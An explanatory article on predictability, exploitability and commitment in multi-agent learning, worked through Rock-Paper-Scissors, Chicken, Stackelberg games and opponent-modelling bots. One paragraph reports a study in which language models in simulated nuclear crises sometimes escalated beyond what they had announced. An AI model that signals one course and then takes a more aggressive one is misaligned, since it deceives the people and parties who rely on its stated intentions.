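# Predictability and exploitability in multi-agent learning

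## What it means to be predictable and to be exploitable

Multi-agent learning is a field between machine learning and game theory that studies agents learning to act alongside other agents, which may also be learning. The agents are mostly computer programs, such as poker bots or bidding systems. How well each agent does depends on what the others do, so it can benefit from predicting them and may do worse if they can predict it.

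How much a player loses by being predictable depends on the game. If someone throws rock in every round of Rock-Paper-Scissors, an opponent who notices can throw paper and win every time. In the game of Chicken, two cars race towards each other and whoever swerves loses. A driver who never swerves is just as predictable as the rock player, but knowing this doesn't help the other driver win, because the best response is to swerve. Both players are fully predictable, but only the rock player is exploitable. Each follows an *extreme strategy*, one that puts all or nearly all its weight on a single action whatever the others do.

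### The two games

Game theorists write small games as a *payoff matrix*. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and the cell shows what each earns, with the row player's payoff first. Rock-Paper-Scissors pays 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Paper** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Scissors** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

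The two numbers in every cell add up to zero, which makes this a *zero-sum game*: one player's gain is the other's loss. Chicken is different:

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Here the payoffs in each cell add up to 6, 5 or 0, so the drivers can both do well or both do badly, which makes this a *general-sum game*. How each driver ranks the outcomes matters more than the exact numbers. *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) gives the lone swerver 2 and each driver in a crash 1, but the drivers still face the same dilemma.

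A *strategy* (machine-learning researchers say *policy*) is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A single round has only one situation, so the rule is just a list of probabilities. A *pure strategy* gives one action probability one. A *mixed strategy* spreads the probability across actions, and Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined it as a set of non-negative numbers, one per action, that add up to one. The payoff of a mixed strategy is the average over the random draws.

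A *best response* is a strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the other player. Paper is the best response to always-rock. Against a player who throws all three with equal probability, every throw averages 0, so every strategy is a best response. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to throw uniformly at random.

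Chicken has three. Two of them are visible in the matrix: if one driver goes straight and the other swerves, neither can gain by changing alone, and they earn (4, 1) or (1, 4). To find the third, suppose that the other driver swerves with probability $q$. Then

- swerving earns $3q + 1(1-q) = 1 + 2q$,
- going straight earns $4q + 0(1-q) = 4q$.

A driver will randomise only if the two actions have equal expected payoffs, which happens at $q = 1/2$. The same goes for the other driver, so in the third equilibrium both toss a fair coin. Each then gets an average payoff of 2, and they crash in a quarter of the rounds.

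In Chicken, simple learners tend to end up at one of the lopsided equilibria, where one player goes straight and the other swerves. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) found this with two naive learners, each of which adjusted its own play while ignoring that the other was adjusting too. Small differences in their starting parameters determined which one always went straight and which always swerved. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) likewise found that simulated players of one-off Chicken were heavily attracted to the pure equilibria, though several mixed resting points also appeared in repeated play. Ordinary learning can therefore produce a driver who never swerves, even if it wasn't designed to be a bully.

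The matrices also determine each player's *security level*, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. In Rock-Paper-Scissors the security level is 0, and uniform play guarantees it. In Chicken, a driver who swerves with probability $p$ earns $3p + 4(1-p) = 4 - p$ if the other swerves and $p$ if the other goes straight. The smaller of these is $p$, so the driver is guaranteed $p$. This is largest at $p = 1$, so the security level is 1, which the driver guarantees by always swerving.

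In a two-player zero-sum game, a player's security level equals their equilibrium payoff, which is called the *value of the game*. In general-sum games, Damer and Gini (2017) point out in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, the security level (their term is "safety value") can be lower than the player's payoff in any equilibrium. In Chicken, it equals the swerver's payoff in the equilibria where only one player swerves, and is half the average payoff of players who toss a coin.

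### Four players

A player is *predictable* if others can forecast its next action better than chance, or if they know its rule. It is *exploitable* if another player can gain at its expense by acting on knowledge of its strategy, or of the way it learns. One player for each combination:

| Player | Next action | Best reply | Player's average payoff against that reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | certain | paper | −1 |
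| Always straight (Chicken) | certain | swerve | 4 |
| Uniform over rock, paper, scissors | one chance in three | anything | 0 |
| 60% scissors, 20% rock, 20% paper | uncertain | rock | −0.4 |

Knowing that a driver always goes straight helps an opponent who would otherwise have gone straight too, because the opponent can swerve and earn 1 instead of 0. But the same swerve raises the always-straight driver's payoff from 0 to 4, so the opponent does not gain at that driver's expense. The strategy also requires no intelligence. A commenter in the forum discussion *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* remarked that "The rock wins at chicken", and a rock that can only go straight would earn 4 against any driver who recognized what it was.

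In Chicken, a predictable player can be exploited in the full sense of the term. If a rival that would have swerved knows that a driver always swerves, it can go straight instead, which raises its own payoff from 3 to 4 and cuts the driver's from 3 to 1. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of test scenarios for multi-agent learning, includes a version of Chicken in which the agent under test scores well by playing hawk (straight) against a partner committed to dove (swerve), and dove against one that typically plays hawk.

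Whether an agent can be exploited therefore depends more on which behavior others can predict than on how reliably they can predict it. Predictability becomes a problem when others can count on the agent's restraint. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models announced what they would do and then acted in simulated nuclear crises. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 followed its announcements so closely that, on the paper's reading, it seemed credibly non-threatening and invited aggression. Anthropic's Claude matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation but went beyond them 70% of the time at middle levels. Cooperative habits may carry a similar risk. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) suggests that agents from positive-sum games may have learned to cooperate in a way that others can exploit, though it studies only zero-sum games and doesn't test this.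 *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* uses "exploitable" in a similar sense when discussing bargaining, where the "exploitable sucker" is whoever accepts a greedy demand to keep the peace.

The mostly-scissors player is the opposite case, since it is hard to forecast and still loses. Rock beats it 60% of the time, ties 20% and loses 20%, for an average gain of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points a round. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) includes a bot with exactly these probabilities in a population of 43. Over 1,000 rounds, the bot lost 399.8 points to its strongest opponent, close to the predicted 400. Against their own strongest opponents, an always-rock bot lost 1,000 points and a uniformly random bot lost about 1.

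The mostly-scissors player is somewhat predictable, since guessing scissors every time is right 60% of the time rather than a third. Standard Rock-Paper-Scissors has no example of a player who is exploitable but completely unpredictable, because only uniform play is safe in it and any departure from uniform gives a forecaster an edge. Such a player does exist if the winner gets 2 and the loser −2 when rock beats scissors, with the other payoffs unchanged. Always playing rock then earns an average of (0 − 1 + 2)/3 = 1/3 a round from the uniform player. A forecaster can still guess that player's throws only a third of the time, but randomising protects a player only if the probabilities fit the payoffs.

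### Three things to predict

Calling an opponent predictable can mean that others can foresee its next action, its strategy, or how its strategy changes with experience.

Predicting the *next action* is the hardest kind of prediction when the opponent randomises. As Damer and Gini observe, nobody can predict the exact throw without knowing the device that generates it. However, predicting the opponent's *strategy* is often enough to profit. A player who throws rock against the mostly-scissors bot earns 0.4 a round on average without being sure of the bot's next throw.

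A player can also be predictable in theory but hard to exploit in practice. Damer and Gini imagine a player who takes its random numbers from the digits of π. Its every move is in theory certain, but an opponent can't check all the fixed sequences that somebody might be using, so Damer and Gini think it reasonable to treat such a player as if it were really randomising. The population of Lanctot and colleagues includes a π bot. The rival that did best against it took 81 points from it in 1,000 rounds, far more than any rival took from the random bot, but averaged over the whole population the π bot finished slightly ahead. Some of the 81 points may be luck, because a fixed sequence can happen to suit a particular rival, and if that rival doesn't randomise either, the same luck recurs in every match.

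A *learning rule* is the procedure that turns experience into a strategy. One of the other bots throws whatever beats its opponent's most frequent choice so far. The bot's throws change during the match, so how often it has thrown rock would be a poor guide to the next round. But an opponent that knows the rule can predict the bot's next throw each round by counting its own past throws. If the opponent's most frequent throw so far is rock, the bot will throw paper, and scissors wins. One rival took 999 of a possible 1,000 points by this method or an equivalent one. A standard learning method called fictitious play has much the same weakness. It assumes that the opponent's past frequencies will continue and best-responds to them, and Damer and Gini call it easily predictable for that reason.

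The boundary between a strategy and a learning rule depends partly on what counts as the game. If the whole match counts as one game, then "beat the most common throw so far" is a strategy for that game. The distinction is still useful because the best response to an opponent that learns can differ from the best response to one that doesn't. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, part of a course on the subject, illustrates this with two friends who want to go to a concert together, one of whom prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Each gets 2 at their favourite concert, 1 at the other, and nothing if they split up.

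Suppose the Bach lover currently always picks Bach. If that will never change, the Stravinsky lover should also choose Bach and get 1 each time. But if the Bach lover is learning from rewards, the Stravinsky lover can do better by never choosing Bach. Both get nothing at first. Since Bach no longer earns a reward, the learner eventually tries Stravinsky and finds that it does, and from then on the Stravinsky lover gets 2 each time. Choosing actions for their effect on what another player learns is called *opponent shaping*.

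The always-straight driver depends on the other driver having the same kind of foresight, or on luck. It does well when the other driver predicts that it will go straight and swerves to get 1 instead of 0. Against another driver who never swerves, it gets 0 in every round.

### Why the zero-sum measure does not carry over

In zero-sum games, the standard measure of a strategy's *exploitability* is how much more than the value of the game an opponent wins by playing a best response to it. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, where the value is 0, always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, the mostly-scissors strategy 0.4, and the uniform strategy 0.

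Many papers instead measure the exploitability of a whole set of strategies. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) and *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) average how much each player could gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. The result is zero exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) adds up the players' shortfalls from the equilibrium value instead of averaging, so its figures are twice as large.

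In a two-player zero-sum game the choice between the two styles hardly matters. Write $u_1$ and $u_2$ for the payoffs and $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the strategies. The two gains from deviating add up to

$$\left[\max_a u_1(a, s_2) - u_1(s_1, s_2)\right] + \left[\max_b u_2(s_1, b) - u_2(s_1, s_2)\right].$$

Since $u_1 + u_2 = 0$, the two subtracted terms cancel. One remaining term depends only on $s_2$ and the other only on $s_1$. Measured relative to the value of the game, each is the exploitability of one player, regardless of the opponent's strategy.

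In Chicken, the subtracted terms don't cancel, so the score no longer splits into a separate part for each player. If one driver goes straight and the other swerves, neither can gain by changing, and the pair scores 0. If both go straight, each could gain 1 by swerving, and the pair scores 1, the average of the two gains. The same always-straight driver appears in both pairs, so the score must also depend on the other driver.

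Exploitability could be measured from one player's payoffs alone, as how far a strategy can fall below the security level against the most damaging opponent. In zero-sum games, this is the same as the usual measure of exploitability. In Chicken, however, it ranks always swerving and always driving straight in the wrong order. Always swerving has a shortfall of 0 because it never earns less than the security level of 1, even though every rival who knows the strategy will drive straight. The shortfall for always driving straight is 1, since it can earn 0, but rivals who know the strategy will swerve.

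In Chicken, the opponent that does the most damage to a driver who always goes straight also hurts itself. To hold that driver to a payoff of 0, the opponent must go straight too and crash, giving up the 1 it could have had by swerving. The always-straight driver is then badly hurt, even though nobody has profited from it.

Damer and Gini added two actions, Spock and Lizard, to Rock-Paper-Scissors to make a game where the difference between selfish and hostile opponents is subtler. Some pairings add 0.5 to both players' payoffs, and others subtract 0.5 from both. Against someone who always throws Spock, a selfish opponent throws Paper, which earns 1.5 and leaves the Spock player with −0.5. A purely hostile opponent throws Lizard, which earns only 0.5 but leaves the Spock player with −1.5. Always throwing Spock is therefore exploitable by 0.5 and vulnerable to a loss of 1.5, so the two values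 must be reported separately.

The baseline is also not well defined in every game. Nash called a game *solvable* if players can combine strategies from different equilibria and still be in equilibrium. Two-player zero-sum games are always solvable, which is why they have a single value. Chicken is not solvable, because combining "straight" from the equilibrium in which the first driver wins with "straight" from the one in which the second driver wins leads to a crash, which is not an equilibrium. The same driver gets 4, 2 or 1 depending on the equilibrium, so "more than the value of the game" has no definite meaning.

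Researchers who work on both kinds of game therefore tend to switch measures. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) reports exploitability for its zero-sum games, but for its general-sum games it reports the strategy's own payoff against a best-responding opponent. On that measure always-straight scores 4 and always-swerve scores 1, so it at least ranks the two strategies correctly. But it assumes that the opponent maximizes its own payoff, so it doesn't cover a driver who would rather crash than give way.

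## Settling who moves first and what each player sees

The payoff matrices for Rock-Paper-Scissors and Chicken leave out who moves first and what the other player sees before replying. Either can change the result, even if the players and the payoffs stay the same. Four arrangements cover most cases:

- Both players choose at the same time.
- One player moves first, and the other sees the action before replying.
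- One player moves first, but the other doesn't see the action.
- One player announces a mixed strategy that it can't change afterwards, but hides the action it draws until the other has replied.

A player makes a *commitment* when it fixes its strategy before the other player chooses, in a way the other can see and believe. An unseen first move is not a commitment, because the other player has nothing to respond to. Game theorists call the player who commits the *leader* and the one who responds the *follower*, and they often call the game a Stackelberg game, after von Stackelberg, who in 1934 studied two firms deciding in turn how much to produce.

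The table shows what the players earn if both choose well, with the first mover's payoff first.

| Arrangement | Rock-Paper-Scissors | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 0, 0 | 4, 1 or 1, 4 or 2, 2 |
| First action seen | −1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| First action unseen | 0, 0 | 4, 1 or 1, 4 or 2, 2 |
| Mixture announced, draw hidden | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |

In Rock-Paper-Scissors, an opponent who sees the leader's throw before choosing its own can win every round, gaining 1 each time. An opponent who sees only the leader's mixture gains nothing if the mixture is uniform, but can gain an average of 0.4 a round if it is the mostly-scissors mixture.

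Von Neumann's *minimax theorem* of 1928 shows that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a mixture that is safe to announce. If $u$ is the first player's payoff, $x$ its mixed strategy and $y$ the opponent's, then

$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) = \min_y \max_x u(x,y).$$

The left side is what the first player can get if it must reveal its mixture before the opponent chooses. The right side is what it can get if the opponent reveals first. Both equal the value of the game, so the order doesn't matter as long as the action drawn from the revealed mixture stays hidden.

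In Chicken, the leader wants the follower to see its action. The follower swerves if it sees the leader go straight, so the leader gets 4 rather than the 1 it would get by swerving.

Announcing a mixture doesn't improve on this. If the leader commits to going straight with probability $x$, the follower earns $3(1-x) + x = 3 - 2x$ by swerving and $4(1-x) = 4 - 4x$ by going straight, so it swerves whenever $x$ is above 1/2. As long as the follower swerves, the leader earns $4x + 3(1-x) = 3 + x$, which is highest at $x = 1$. The leader's best mixture is therefore to go straight with certainty, which leaves no random outcome to hide from the follower.

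A leader still does well with a weaker commitment. A leader who announces a 51% chance of going straight earns 3.51 and the follower earns 1.98, while each driver earns 2 when both toss coins at the same time.

If the first driver's move is hidden, the second driver knows no more than in the simultaneous game. Standard theory therefore treats the two games as the same, and all three equilibria remain possible.

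### Computing the best commitment

The most a leader can earn by committing, when the follower best-responds, is its *Stackelberg value*. Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025), in *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent*, write it as

$$\max_x \; \max_{b \in BR(x)} u_1(x,b),$$

where $x$ is the leader's mixed strategy, $BR(x)$ is the set of the follower's best responses to it, and $u_1$ is the leader's payoff. The second maximum means that a follower with several equally good replies picks the one the leader likes most. Without that assumption the leader might be able to approach the best payoff but never quite reach it.

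Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2006 how to find this value by solving one small optimisation problem for each of the follower's actions. As Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011), in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, explain, the follower always has a best response that doesn't randomise, so it is enough to consider its actions one at a time. For each follower action $b$, the leader solves

$$\max_x \sum_a x_a\, u_1(a,b)$$

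subject to

$$\sum_a x_a\, u_2(a,b) \ge \sum_a x_a\, u_2(a,b') \quad \text{for every other follower action } b',$$

with the probabilities $x_a$ non-negative and adding up to one. The constraint says that $b$ must be a best response for the follower, whose payoff is $u_2$. Everything in the problem is linear in $x$, so it is a *linear program*, which a computer can solve in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. Some of these programs may have no solution, because nothing the leader does would make that action a best response. The leader solves the rest and uses the strategy from the one with the highest payoff.

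Conitzer and Korzhyk illustrate this with a game in which randomising helps:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up earns the row player 1 more than Down whatever the column player does, so in simultaneous play the row player picks Up, the column player best-responds with Left, and each gets 1. Now suppose the row player leads and plays Up with probability $p$.

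1. To make Left a best response, the leader needs $p \ge 1-p$. It then earns $p$, which is at most 1.
2. To make Right a best response, it needs $1-p \ge p$. It then earns $3p + 2(1-p) = 2 + p$, which is at most 2.5, at $p = 1/2$.

The leader announces that it will toss a coin to choose between Up and Down, and earns 2.5. If it had to commit to a single action, it would earn at most 2, by choosing Down. The coin toss earns more because the leader plays Up as often as it can while still giving the follower enough reason to choose Right. The follower could be indifferent at exactly 50% Up, but at 49% it strictly prefers Right, and the leader still earns 2.49.

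The calculation requires both players' payoffs. A leader that doesn't know the follower's payoffs has to learn them from the follower's replies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that this can take a number of rounds exponential in the number of the follower's actions when the follower responds to the leader's average past play. If the leader already knows the payoffs, it can repeat the computed strategy every round. Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that any reasonable learning algorithm eventually best-responds to a leader whose strategy never changes.

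### What leading guarantees

The *value of commitment* is how much more a leader earns by committing than by playing simultaneously. In the Up-Down game it is 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. In Chicken it is 0, 2 or 3, depending on which equilibrium the drivers would otherwise reach.

In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy in a two-player game does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. They proved the same for any *correlated equilibrium*, in which a mediator draws a pair of actions and privately tells each player its own, and neither player can gain by disobeying. In Chicken, the mediator could be a traffic light that tells one driver, picked at random with equal chances, to go straight and the other to swerve. Each driver would average 2.5, which is less than the leader's 4.

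Conitzer and Korzhyk's short proof merges the separate linear programs into one, in which the leader draws a pair of actions, plays its own and recommends the other to the follower. This is the standard program for a correlated equilibrium without the constraints that make the leader want to obey, which are unnecessary because the leader has already committed. Removing constraints from a maximisation problem can't lower the maximum, so the leader gets at least its best correlated equilibrium payoff. The merged program always has an optimal solution in which the follower gets the same recommendation every time, so the leader can do just as well by announcing an ordinary mixed strategy.

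The guarantee doesn't extend to leaders who have to reveal their action. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, a leader whose throw is visible gets −1, while the equilibrium payoff is 0. Some commitments also lead to outcomes that simultaneous play could have produced. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that, barring special ties in the payoffs, if the best commitment is a single action, then that action and the follower's reply already form a Nash equilibrium. In Chicken, for example, going straight while the other driver swerves is already an equilibrium, and commitment lets the leader choose it over the other two equilibria.

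With three or more players, most of von Stengel and Zamir's conclusions no longer hold, and what the leader tells each follower starts to matter. Conitzer and Korzhyk imagine a wildlife manager, a lion and a photographer. The manager goes to one of two open places, A or B, and earns 1 if the lion comes into the open and 2 if they meet. The lion gets 1 if it avoids people, which it can guarantee by hiding. The photographer gets 2 for finding the lion, 1 for staying at home and 0 for a wasted trip.

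The manager's best plan is to choose A or B by coin toss, privately send the lion to the other place, and tell the photographer to stay at home. The lion is safe, the photographer doesn't know where to look, and the manager earns 1. With a public commitment and no private messages, the manager could earn only 0.5. It would have to pick one place for certain, because any randomising would make both open places risky for the lion. But if the lion then went to the other place more than half the time, the photographer would go there too, and the lion would rather hide.

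### When information hurts the player who has it

Having information can hurt a player in a game if the other players know they have it and change their behaviour in response. Someone making a decision alone doesn't face this risk, because they can always ignore the information.

Suppose two drivers in a game of Chicken would each toss a coin to decide whether to swerve or go straight, for an average payoff of 2 each. Now suppose one driver secretly sees the other's action before choosing. Half the time the other swerves, so the informed driver goes straight and gets 4. Half the time the other goes straight, so the informed driver swerves and gets 1. The informed driver's average rises to 2.5, so the information is worth 0.5.

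Now suppose the other driver learns, before choosing, that the observer will see its move. It goes straight every time because it knows the observer will swerve. The observer's payoff drops to 1, half of what it earned when it saw nothing. The observer would do better to cover its eyes, but only if the other driver could see it do so and knew that it couldn't peek. Both drivers may then want to commit first, which can lead to a crash.

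The follower in the Up-Down game loses in the same way, getting 1 in the simultaneous game but 0.5 when it sees the leader announce a coin toss. In both this game and the earlier one, the leader reduces the follower's payoff to its security level, which is the lowest payoff any commitment can impose on a best-responding follower.

Moving second isn't always a disadvantage, though. *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games* (von Stengel, 2010) compares moving second with simultaneous play for two identical firms. Under some regularity conditions, the follower earns either more than the leader or less than it would have earned in the simultaneous game. When firms compete on price, for instance, the follower can benefit from undercutting a price it has already seen.

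In Rock-Paper-Scissors, seeing the other player's throw before choosing helps even if the other player knows it will be seen, because every throw can be beaten. Before giving an agent more information, a designer therefore needs to ask whether the other agents will know it has that information and how they could respond.

### A slightly unreliable view

So far the follower has either seen the leader's action perfectly or not at all. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that even a small chance of error in what the follower sees eliminates the first mover's advantage.

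Chicken is a poor example of this because the leader's favourite outcome is already an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. If the follower expects the leader to go straight, it swerves whatever the noisy signal shows, and the leader has no reason to change. But noise also brings back a rival equilibrium, in which the follower is convinced that the leader will swerve, so it dismisses a "straight" signal as an error and goes straight itself. The leader can therefore still get a payoff of 4, but is no longer guaranteed it.

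*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) uses a game close to Bagwell's two-by-two example. The game represents two firms choosing quantities, where S is the quantity each would produce if one firm led and C is the quantity each would produce if they chose simultaneously.

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
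| **Leader plays C** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower does best by matching the leader's choice. The leader earns 1.60 more from C than from S whatever the follower does. In simultaneous play, both therefore choose C and the leader gets 3.20. If the follower sees the leader's choice before choosing, the leader can play S, and the follower will match it, giving the leader 4.80.

Now suppose the follower gets a wrong signal with probability $\varepsilon$, say 1%. Could there be an equilibrium in which the leader always plays S?

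1. If the leader always plays S, the follower knows that any "C" signal is an error.
2. The follower therefore ignores the signal and always plays S.
3. Since the follower ignores the signal, the leader can switch to C without any consequences and earn 6.40 instead of 4.80.

So the leader won't stick to S, and the supposed equilibrium fails. The only pure-strategy equilibrium is that of the simultaneous game, in which both players choose C. The argument holds for any nonzero error.

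van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's claim depends on ignoring mixed strategies. His game always has a mixed equilibrium that is close to the leader's preferred outcome when the noise is small. In Huck and Müller's version, the leader plays S with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and C with probability $\varepsilon$. A "C" signal is then equally likely to be an error or a real C, and with these payoffs that makes the follower indifferent between its two actions. The follower always plays S after an "S" signal. After a "C" signal, it plays S with probability

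$$\frac{1-4\varepsilon}{2-4\varepsilon},$$

which makes the leader indifferent too. With 1% noise, the follower plays S after 49% of "C" signals and the leader earns about 4.78 on average. With 10% noise, the leader earns 4.60. Both are close to the 4.80 it gets from perfect observation and far above the 3.20 of simultaneous play.

There is also a second mixed equilibrium, which approaches the simultaneous outcome as the noise disappears, so predicting which one the players will reach still requires a theory of equilibrium selection. Van Damme and Hurkens combined two existing theories, and the combination selects the equilibrium that favours the leader. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the analysis to many players. They found that, except in games with special payoffs, at least one of the outcomes that rational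 players could reach under perfect observation has equilibria close to it when the noise is small.

Charging the follower to observe the leader raises much the same problem. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the leader returns equilibrium payoffs to what they would be if the leader's action were invisible. If the follower is already sure what the leader will do, it has no reason to pay, and a leader that nobody is watching has no reason to keep its commitment. In that analysis, commitment regains its value if the players make mistakes but make costlier ones less often. Mixed strategies can also preserve its value. In Pelosse (2024), *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, the follower chooses how precise a signal to buy, and a mixed equilibrium preserves the full value of commitment.

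### What people do

Huck and Müller tested the two predictions on 120 economics undergraduates in Berlin. In each of three sessions, 20 students played as leaders and 20 as followers for five rounds, and nobody met the same opponent twice. One session had perfect signals, one had 1% errors and one had 10% errors. To produce the errors, the students drew numbered chips from an urn. This is how many of the 20 leaders chose S in each round:

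| Signal errors | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 17 | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| 1% | 13 | 16 | 18 | 17 | 19 |
| 10% | 7 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 14 |

Leaders in the noisy sessions moved towards S, whereas Bagwell's prediction implied that they would drift towards C. With 1% errors, 18 of the 20 pairs reached the leader's preferred outcome in the last round. With 10% errors, leaders were discouraged at first and only 7 chose S, but 14 did by the end.

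In the session without noise, the number of leaders choosing S fell after the third round, although theory predicts S most clearly there. Huck and Müller attribute this mainly to boredom, since only 3 of the 23 C choices followed a bad experience with S, but they say some leaders may also have wanted to be fair. The published version of *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, which covers four levels of signal quality, likewise found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

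The payoffs may explain why commitment survived. Bagwell's argument holds only if the follower is so sure of the leader's choice that it treats every contrary signal as an error. But in the last round of the 10% session, 6 of the 20 leaders chose C, so a "C" signal was right about 79% of the time and the follower's best response was to believe it. When followers believe the signals, a leader earns 4.48 on average from S and 3.52 from C.

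In general, a follower benefits from using the signal whenever leaders choose C more often than the signal is wrong. In a group of 20, one leader choosing C is enough to outweigh a 1% error rate. Likewise, if a learning agent occasionally plays C to explore, the follower would have a reason to keep using the signal as long as the agent does so more often than the signal is wrong.

Move order can also affect how people play when they can't see earlier moves. Rapoport (1997), in *Order of Play in Strategically Equivalent Games in Extensive Form*, found this effect in games that standard theory treats as identical because they differ only in the order of unseen moves. One explanation is that the order helps people choose between equilibria. In Chicken, the driver who moves second might assume that the first has already chosen to go straight, and so swerve.

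Weber, Camerer and Knez (2004), in *Timing and Virtual Observability in Ultimatum Bargaining and "Weak Link" Coordination Games*, tested whether move order still matters when it can't favour one player's preferred equilibrium. In a weak-link game, everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort in the group, so all the players prefer the same equilibrium. Move order slightly changed behaviour in this game and in bargaining over how to split a sum of money, even though later players couldn't see earlier moves. A designer can therefore expect order alone to influence which equilibrium people reach in a game like Chicken, but shouldn't rely on it as a substitute for letting the follower see the first move.

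### Training a leader and a follower

The linear programs work when the game is small enough to write down as a matrix. In larger games, researchers train the leader and follower by reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its policy based on the rewards it receives. But the leader can't tell how good a commitment is until the follower has learned to respond to it. If both learn at once, the leader may judge a commitment by the replies of a follower that is still adapting to the previous one.

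*Bi-level Actor-Critic for Multi-agent Coordination* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) built the order of moves into training. The follower learns how to respond to the leader's action, and the leader learns which action is best given that response. The method reached the Stackelberg outcome in small matrix games, and in a simulated highway merge it found a solution that treated the two cars differently. Although one agent leads during training, both can act at the same time afterwards. Because the order then applies only to how they learned, an agent that hasn't trained with them has no reason to follow it.

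Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2023), in *Oracles & Followers*, trained the follower to respond to many different leaders by giving it information about the policy it was facing. The leader could then try new policies against a follower that already knew how to respond, so training needed much less data than earlier methods. A follower that sees the leader's policy knows more than one that sees only a single action. This extra information makes no difference in Chicken if the leader always goes straight, but in other games it can determine whether a mixed commitment works.

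### What to write down before training

The same payoffs can call for opposite behaviour, so a designer should settle the order of moves and the flow of information before choosing a training method. A specification should answer at least these questions:

1. Who acts first, and can they change the action after the other player has seen it? A driver who can still swerve at the last moment hasn't committed to going straight.
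2. What does the other player see: the action, the mixture, an announcement, or nothing? If it sees the mixture, how does it know that the leader is really following it?
3. How often is the observation wrong, and what does it cost to look? The designer should compare the error rate with how often the leader explores.
4. What does each player know about what the other sees? The secret observer in Chicken earned 2.5, and the observer whose rival knew about it earned 1.
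5. Does the leader know the follower's payoffs, and what does the follower do when two replies are equally good?

Real situations often fall between the four arrangements. In security work, for instance, a guard force commits to a random patrol schedule, and an attacker may watch for weeks to learn the probabilities without knowing where the guards will be today. Los Angeles airport has used such random schedules for its checkpoints and dog teams. But *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) points out that an attacker may be able to observe only some aspects of the guards' actions. The guards can commit only to what the attacker can observe, so the specification should list the visible and hidden parts separately.

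If the agents commit in stages, the specification also has to say how each one checks that the other has completed its step. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) discusses agents that take turns giving up some of their options, much as two countries might take turns dismantling warheads. Each agent must be able to verify the other's latest reduction before making its next one, and neither agent should ever be able to gain by stopping partway.

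The training software has to match the specification too. A program meant to run a simultaneous game may still process the agents one after the other, and if the second agent's input includes the first agent's current move, the game is no longer simultaneous. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the second agent would then win every round, and people could easily mistake it for an excellent predictor. In Chicken, the same bug would benefit the first agent, which could learn to go straight every time because its opponent would see the move and swerve.

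## Finding out whether an opponent can be predicted

Once a designer has settled who moves first and who sees what, the agent can start recording what its opponent does. It then has to choose a class of models, collect enough observations, and repeatedly compare the opponent's play with equilibrium play as the match goes on. The agent can only find patterns that at least one of its models can represent, so the choice of models limits every later step.

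### Choosing a class of models

The simplest model is a frequency count. If the opponent has thrown scissors in 60 of 100 rounds, the model forecasts a 60% chance of scissors in the next one. The count ignores the order of the throws, so it fails against a player who rotates through rock, paper and scissors. Each throw makes up about a third of the total, as it would for a uniformly random player, but anyone who spots the rotation can win every round.

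Keeping a separate count for each recent history solves this. With separate counts for the throws that follow rock, paper and scissors, the rotation becomes obvious within a few rounds. Programmers call this method a string finder. According to *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice*, a 2025 forum post about writing bots for the game, most of the better bots run one string finder on the opponent's moves and another on both players' moves.

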